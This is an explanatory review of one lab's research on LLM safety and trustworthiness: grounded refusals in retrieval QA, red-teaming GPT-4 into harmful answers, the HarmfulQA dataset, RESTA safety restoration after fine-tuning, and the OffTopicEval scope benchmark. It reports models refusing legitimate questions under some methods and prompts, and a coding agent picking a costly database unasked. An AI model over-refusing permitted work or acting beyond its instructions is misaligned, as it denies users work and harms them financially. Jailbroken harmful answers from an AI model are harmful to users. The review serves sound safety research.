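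Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, proposed a measure of how well a model does its part of this job, whatever the quality of the search. Poria was a co-author, as was Hai Leong Chieu of DSO National Laboratories, which also funds the lab's work on hallucination. The measure, Trust-Score, averages three F1 scores:

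$$\text{Trust-Score} = \tfrac{1}{3}\,(F1_{GR} + F1_{AC} + F1_{GC})$$

$F1_{GR}$, for grounded refusals, measures whether a model answers when the documents support at least part of the correct answer and refuses when they support none of it. $F1_{AC}$ measures answer correctness. $F1_{GC}$, for grounded citations, uses a separate model to check whether the cited documents support each statement and whether the citations are relevant.

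When Song and colleagues score answer correctness, they count only the claims that the documents support. Suppose a full answer has four claims and the documents support two. Under the usual measure, a model that remembered all four from training would score 100%, and one that kept to the documents would score at most 50%. Under Song and colleagues' measure, the second model can also score 100%.

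Trust-Align is the matching training method. The team collected about 10,000 questions from the training portions of three question-answering datasets and paired them with different mixtures of relevant and irrelevant documents. For each answerable case, GPT-4 assembled a good answer with citations from the known correct claims. For unanswerable cases, the good answer was a refusal. The bad answers were mistakes made by a fine-tuned LLaMA-2 model, and the team kept the worst half. This gave 19,000 pairs for direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to produce the good answer in each pair and less likely to produce the bad one.

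The table compares the results for LLaMA-3 8B with those of FRONT, an earlier method for training models to cite sources.

| Test set | Answerable questions | FRONT: answered | FRONT: Trust-Score | Trust-Align: answered | Trust-Align: Trust-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 64% | 99% | 56.7 | 56% | 69.2 |
| QAMPARI | 30% | 100% | 18.9 | 22% | 55.0 |
| ELI5 | 21% | 100% | 27.2 | 16% | 44.9 |

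FRONT's model answered almost every question, including hundreds for which the documents lacked an answer. Learning to refuse accounts for most of the improvement on ASQA. When the team left the unanswerable questions out of the training data, the Trust-Align model answered every question and its score fell to 59.0. But learning to refuse also lowered answer correctness on ASQA, which was 53.9 compared with 62.3 for FRONT, partly because the Trust-Align model refused some questions it could have answered.

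ExpertQA, a fourth dataset, is a better check because the training questions came from the same three datasets as the other tests. On ExpertQA, the tuned LLaMA-3 scored 54.9 overall and GPT-4, given only instructions and examples, scored 54.7. GPT-4 answered 72% of the questions, while LLaMA-3 answered 16%. GPT-4 scored higher on answer correctness, 41.3 against 27.4, but LLaMA-3 was more accurate about when to refuse.

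Which is better depends on the use. Someone checking what a set of contracts says needs a system that indicates when the answer isn't in them. The same caution could be a nuisance in a general assistant, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that in many applications models are expected to use their own knowledge as well.

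## Safety research: HarmfulQA, RESTA and OffTopicEval

InstructEval tested whether a model could pick out the less harmful of two replies. Two months later, in August 2023, the lab tested what models write themselves. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models using Chain of Utterances for Safety-Alignment*, Bhardwaj and Poria (2023) got harmful answers from GPT-4 in 65% of their tests and from ChatGPT in 73%, not counting tests that a content filter blocked. The rest of the paper covers making a model safer, using a dataset called HarmfulQA and a retrained version of Vicuna-7B called Starling.

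### HarmfulQA and Starling

ChatGPT generated HarmfulQA from the team's instructions. It supplied ten topics, such as history and health, with ten subtopics each, and the team then asked it for 20 harmful questions per subtopic. Chemistry and political philosophy did not yield enough questions, and the other 98 subtopics gave 1,960. The team then asked for five conversations about each question in which the responder stays helpful without giving away anything harmful. This produced 9,536 safe conversations. The dataset also has harmful counterparts to 7,356 of them, in which the responder complies.

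Bhardwaj and Poria trained one version of Starling on safe conversations only. Training works by lowering a number called the loss, which for a text $x$ is

$$\ell(x) = -\log p(x)$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability the model gives to the text. The loss is near zero for text the model finds likely and grows as the text becomes less likely. Only the responder's words counted towards it, so the model learned to give the safe replies and not to ask the harmful questions.

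The other version of Starling began with 200 steps on safe and harmful conversations together, with this loss:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{x \in B} \ell(x) \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{x \in R_{>1}} \ell(x) \;-\; \lambda_2 \sum_{x \in R_{\le 1}} \ell(x)\Big]$$

Here $B$ is the set of safe examples in a batch, $R_{>1}$ and $R_{\le 1}$ are the sets of harmful examples with individual losses above 1 and at most 1, respectively, and $N$ is the total number of examples. The team set $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.1$.

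The last term penalises harmful text. Because of its minus sign, lowering $L$ raises the loss on harmful replies that the model is likely to produce, which makes them less likely. But $-\log p$ has no upper limit, so training can always lower $L$ further by making a harmful reply less probable, and this changes weights that also produce ordinary sentences. When the team let this continue, the model stopped generating text. To limit this, the middle term flips the sign once the loss on a harmful reply passes 1, so that training makes the reply more likely again. The team also dropped the harmful replies after 200 steps, because training on them for longer caused a large fall in the score on the MMLU exam questions. Even 200 steps lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

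The team also trained both versions on about 13,000 ordinary questions with helpful answers and 21,000 of the conversations used to train the original Vicuna, to preserve their other skills. As a control, the team trained Vicuna further on the ordinary conversations alone. The table gives the attack success rate on 200 harmful questions, as judged by GPT-4, and scores on the HHH benchmark and MMLU.

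| Model | Attack success rate, red-teaming | Attack success rate, asked directly | HHH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 87.5% | 2.5% | 63.4 | 47.2 |
| Control | 86.0% | 9.5% | 64.8 | 46.5 |
| Starling, safe examples only | 76.5% | 1.5% | 67.1 | 46.7 |
| Starling, safe and harmful examples | 85.5% | 5.0% | 70.1 | 46.5 |

The gain from safe examples is probably real, since the rate fell by a similar amount, from 91.5% to 82.5%, on a second version of the test. But the gain is modest, and a model that still gives harmful answers three times out of four is not safe against anyone who tries to get them.

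The harmful examples made the model's replies hardly any safer under red-teaming, which Bhardwaj and Poria attribute to the unstable training. The loss weights may also have contributed. The brake is ten times as strong as the penalty, so a harmful reply that the model already found fairly unlikely became, in effect, an example to imitate. Yet this version had the best HHH score, mostly because its harmlessness score, which measures how well a model recognises a harmless reply, rose from 68.9 to 81.0.

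In the control experiment, further training on ordinary conversations raised the rate of harmful answers to plain questions from 2.5% to 9.5%. The lab developed its next major safety method in response to this kind of damage.

### RESTA: restoring lost safety

Developers routinely fine-tune a finished chatbot for a new language or task. In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) measured how this affects safety. They took the chat version of Llama-2-7B, which Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuned it on five harmless datasets: general instructions in English, Chinese and Hindi, programming, and school mathematics. They tested parameter-efficient tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, and, separately, full tuning, which changes every weight.

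They also built CatQA, a test set of 550 harmful questions in 11 categories. The categories come from uses that OpenAI and Meta prohibit, and include malware, fraud and tailored financial advice. Before fine-tuning, Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 2.2% of the questions. Afterwards, the rate averaged 33.6% with parameter-efficient tuning and 22.2% with full tuning. With parameter-efficient tuning, the programming data raised the rate most, to 46.4%.

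Nothing in a set of programming exercises rewards a model for refusing a dangerous request, so training can overwrite the weights that made it refuse. The paper treats this as simple arithmetic. Let $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ be the weights of the safe model and $\delta_{\text{safe}}$ the safety vector, the difference between those weights and an estimate of what they would be without safety training. Fine-tuning then gives

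$$\theta_{\text{tuned}} = \theta_{\text{safe}} + \delta_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\delta_{\text{safe}}$$

where $\delta_{\text{task}}$ is the useful change and $\lambda$ is the unknown share of safety training that fine-tuning has undone. RESTA (short for "restoring safety through task arithmetic") adds some of the vector back:

$$\theta_{\text{restored}} = \theta_{\text{tuned}} + \gamma\,\delta_{\text{safe}}, \qquad \gamma = 0.5$$

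For example, if a weight is 0.80 in the safe model and an estimated 0.60 without safety training, its entry in the safety vector is 0.20. Suppose fine-tuning raises the weight by 0.03 for the new task but also lowers it by 0.08 by undoing 40% of the safety training, leaving it at 0.75. With $\gamma = 0.5$, RESTA adds half of 0.20 and gets 0.85. The ideal value, which keeps the task change and all the safety training, is 0.83. RESTA overshoots slightly because it restores 50% of the safety entry when fine-tuning removed only 40%. It corrects billions of weights at once with the same $\gamma$ and needs no further training once the vector exists.

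On CatQA, the average fell to 12.2% with parameter-efficient tuning and 4.3% with full tuning. Some CatQA questions were used to calculate the safety vector, so three other test sets, including a sample of HarmfulQA, are fairer evidence. On those, harmful answers fell from 18.6% to 5.1% with parameter-efficient tuning and from 9.2% to 1.5% with full tuning. The parameter-efficient figures include an extra step called DARE, which sets a random 30% of the fine-tuning changes to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate. DARE reduced harmful answers by about one percentage point.

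RESTA helped less in other languages. On the Chinese version of CatQA, models fine-tuned with parameter-efficient methods gave harmful answers 55% of the time before RESTA and 38% after. The unmodified Llama-2 already gave harmful answers 15% of the time on that test, so there was less safety to restore.

Bhardwaj and colleagues reported little loss of ability. With parameter-efficient tuning, applying RESTA alone left mathematics accuracy unchanged and lowered the programming score from 15.9% to 14.6%, a difference of two problems out of 164. They ran all of these tests on one small model, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

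### How RESTA has held up

Other groups have confirmed that the safety vector works but found that it has greater drawbacks than the original paper suggested. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) compared RESTA with their own method, SafeMERGE, on four models. SafeMERGE checks each layer of the fine-tuned model and blends in the matching layer of a safety-trained model only where the layer's change has drifted from the direction of safety training. The table shows four of their eight comparisons. "Harmful" is the share of unsafe answers on one of their two safety tests.

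| Model and task | Accuracy before tuning | Accuracy after tuning | Accuracy with RESTA | Accuracy with SafeMERGE | Harmful after tuning | Harmful with RESTA | Harmful with SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, mathematics | 22.7 | 27.4 | 24.9 | 27.0 | 27.8 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Llama-2 7B, biomedical questions | 55.2 | 72.6 | 57.1 | 72.2 | 12.5 | 5.8 | 8.1 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, mathematics | 73.8 | 78.2 | 74.2 | 78.5 | 28.3 | 11.9 | 8.8 |
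| Qwen-2.5 7B, mathematics | 54.6 | 77.0 | 56.3 | 78.4 | 22.1 | 18.3 | 10.1 |

In three of the four rows, RESTA erased nearly all of the model's gains from fine-tuning. On Qwen, it did so while removing only a small part of the harm.

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in a larger test of 125 fine-tuned models, reported in *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*. The test included harder cases in which the fine-tuning data contained harmful examples. RESTA's default settings did not produce an effective safety vector. After Yang and colleagues adjusted them, RESTA reduced harmful answers about as well as their own method, which copies a small number of weights back from the original safe model. But RESTA badly damaged performance on three of the five tasks. They attribute this to RESTA changing all the weights, when only some of them matter for safety.

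Both papers promote a rival method, and researchers have less reason to tune a competitor's method well than their own. Still, the two groups found the same weakness using different tasks and mostly different models. RESTA was early and influential, but newer work has moved past it, keeping the basic idea while trying to be more selective. *LSSF* (2026), for example, extracts only the low-rank part of a safety vector, roughly the few patterns of change that account for most of it. *TRACE* (2026) describes merging weights as a dominant approach to restoring safety after fine-tuning, lists RESTA as an example, and finds that such methods still trade safety against usefulness.

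### OffTopicEval: keeping a chatbot to its job

A bank's chatbot should refuse to explain how to launder money, but its owner may also want it to refuse a chemistry question. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, September 2025) named the second requirement operational safety, meaning a model's ability to answer queries within its assigned purpose and refuse those outside it. The team came from NTU, Walled AI Labs, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the computing company Lambda.

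They wrote instructions for 21 assistants. BankHelper, for instance, explains how to check a balance or activate a card, and BookingBot helps people find hotels. Each set of instructions gives the assistant's role, what it may and may not do, rules for resisting manipulation, a standard refusal and some sample exchanges. Every model under test played all 21 assistants and faced three kinds of query:

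- 50 questions within each assistant's job, which it should answer;
- 3,351 plain off-topic questions from MMLU, which it should refuse;
- the same off-topic questions reworded to look as though they belonged to the job, which it should also refuse.

The score is the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate $A$ and the average refusal rate $R$. For Llama-3.3 70B, acceptance was 99.62%, and the refusal rates were 69.73% for plain off-topic questions and 4.21% for disguised ones:

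$$R = \frac{69.73 + 4.21}{2} = 36.97, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{2AR}{A+R} = \frac{2 \times 99.62 \times 36.97}{99.62 + 36.97} = 53.93$$

An ordinary average would be 68.3. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, and a model that answers everything or refuses everything scores zero.

Lei and colleagues conclude that "all evaluated models remain highly operationally unsafe". The evidence is fairly strong for the open-weight models. Scores in the main comparison range from 23.84 for Llama-3.1 8B to 79.96 for Mistral 24B, and most of these models refused fewer than half of the disguised questions. But Lei and colleagues also report scores of 97.45 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 97.09 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models refused at least 95% of off-topic questions, disguised or not, and answered at least 94% of legitimate ones. Lei and colleagues respond that a high score is necessary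 but not sufficient, and they show Claude Opus and GPT-5 each answering an off-topic coding question after it was disguised further. One example per model shows that failure is possible but not how often it happens, and it doesn't make a model that scores 97 highly unsafe in any ordinary sense.

The paper's claim that reasoning before answering makes a model easier to fool also needs qualifying. The seven Qwen-3 models did worse on average when they reasoned, but the results differed by type of model. Five use the same weights for reasoning and for direct answers, and all five did worse when reasoning. The other two have separate versions built for reasoning, and those versions did far better. The 30B model rose from 65.10 to 88.64, higher than the score the paper presents as the best for an open-weight model. How developers train a model to reason probably matters more here than whether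 it reasons.

All these scores describe models from 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about the models companies now deploy.

### Prompt-based remedies

The team tried two instructions added to the end of the user's message. P-ground tells the model to set the message aside and return to its original instructions. Q-ground tells it to first reduce the message to the simplest equivalent question, which removes any disguise. The overall scores follow, with the share of legitimate questions the model still answered under P-ground.

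| Model | No remedy | Q-ground | P-ground | Legitimate questions answered, P-ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 53.9 | 77.2 | 95.0 | 98% |
| Qwen-3 30B | 65.1 | 83.2 | 91.9 | 86% |
| GPT-5 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 91.9 | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 79.9 | 83.6 | 71.4 | 57% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 63.9 | 57.5 | 51.2 | 37% |
| Mistral 24B, in Hindi | 79.1 | 78.8 | 31.3 | 19% |

P-ground turned Llama from one of the weaker models into one of the best, with almost no downside. But it made Gemma refuse most of its legitimate work, and Mistral refuse four in five questions in Hindi. Q-ground was less effective but also less damaging. A company could use either, but only after testing it on its own model and in every language its customers use.

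The team also fine-tuned two models on 2,000 examples, half of them refusals of off-topic questions, and both models' scores fell. Gemma-3 lost 5.6 points, slightly less than it lost with either prompt. Qwen-3 4B fell from 50.92 to 8.89 because it almost entirely stopped refusing.

### Walled AI and WalledEval

Rishabh Bhardwaj, the founder of Walled AI, worked on all three projects. He and Poria also helped write WalledEval, a 2024 toolkit for testing the safety of language models. Walled AI calls itself an "enterprise AI security and governance platform" and offers to enforce its customers' AI policies, so it has a commercial interest in the problem that *OffTopicEval* measures. That is another reason to read the paper's tables before its headline. The team published its code and data, so other researchers can check the scores.

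### Another use of "operational safety"

Papers from 2026 on coding agents, which edit files and run commands, use the term "operational safety" differently. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) define it as the absence of unintended harm during ordinary, well-meant use. In one of their 547 confirmed incidents, a developer asked an agent to set up a small database. The agent chose an enterprise-grade one without warning the developer, who found out six months later from a $2,400 bill. In *SABER*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) judge safety by the state in which an agent leaves a project. The best of the 13 models they tested completed only 31.0% of 716 tasks safely.

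The database agent stayed on its assigned task, so *OffTopicEval* would not have detected a problem. A good score on one kind of operational safety is very weak evidence of the other.

### Poria's position on safety

Poria's published views on safety come from co-authored papers, so his co-authors share them. In 2023 Bhardwaj and Poria defined a safe language model as one whose output "does not pose risks or harm to users while staying helpful". Because this definition includes helpfulness, the lab regularly checks how much its safety methods reduce a model's abilities.

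*OffTopicEval* widens the definition of safety beyond harm to users to include failures that hurt the company running the system. It also claims that an agent that answers a forbidden but harmless query "has fundamentally lost control". "Control" here means the deployer's ability to make a chatbot follow its rules, a much narrower concern than people losing control of very capable AI. The paper argues that a model that cannot spot an obviously off-topic question, with its rules in front of it, can't be trusted with complicated rules either, so a harmless slip suggests that other guardrails may fail too.

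One experiment in the paper partly supports this. After Llama-3.3, acting as a human-resources assistant, had answered one disguised question, its refusal rate fell from 69% to 3% for further disguised questions and from almost 100% to 53% for plain off-topic ones. But Gemma-3 and Mistral still refused nearly all the plain questions after answering a disguised one.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, however, refused only 8% of plain off-topic questions but 78% of disguised ones. A model that had lost its guardrails should do badly on both. Haiku seems instead to answer off-topic questions that look harmless, such as one about chemistry, and to refuse more often when a prompt looks like a trick. Answering off-topic questions still breaks the deployer's rules, but it is a poor predictor of worse failures. The paper doesn't directly test whether models with low scores also give more harmful answers.

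The real-world example in OffTopicEval has a similar problem. The paper cites the case in which Air Canada had to honour an offer its chatbot had made, but the chatbot had given a customer wrong information about a fare, a subject well within its job.

None of the three papers argues for or against regulation, or takes a view on catastrophic risk. *OffTopicEval* cites the EU's AI Act, but only to show that others already regard operating out of scope as a weakness.
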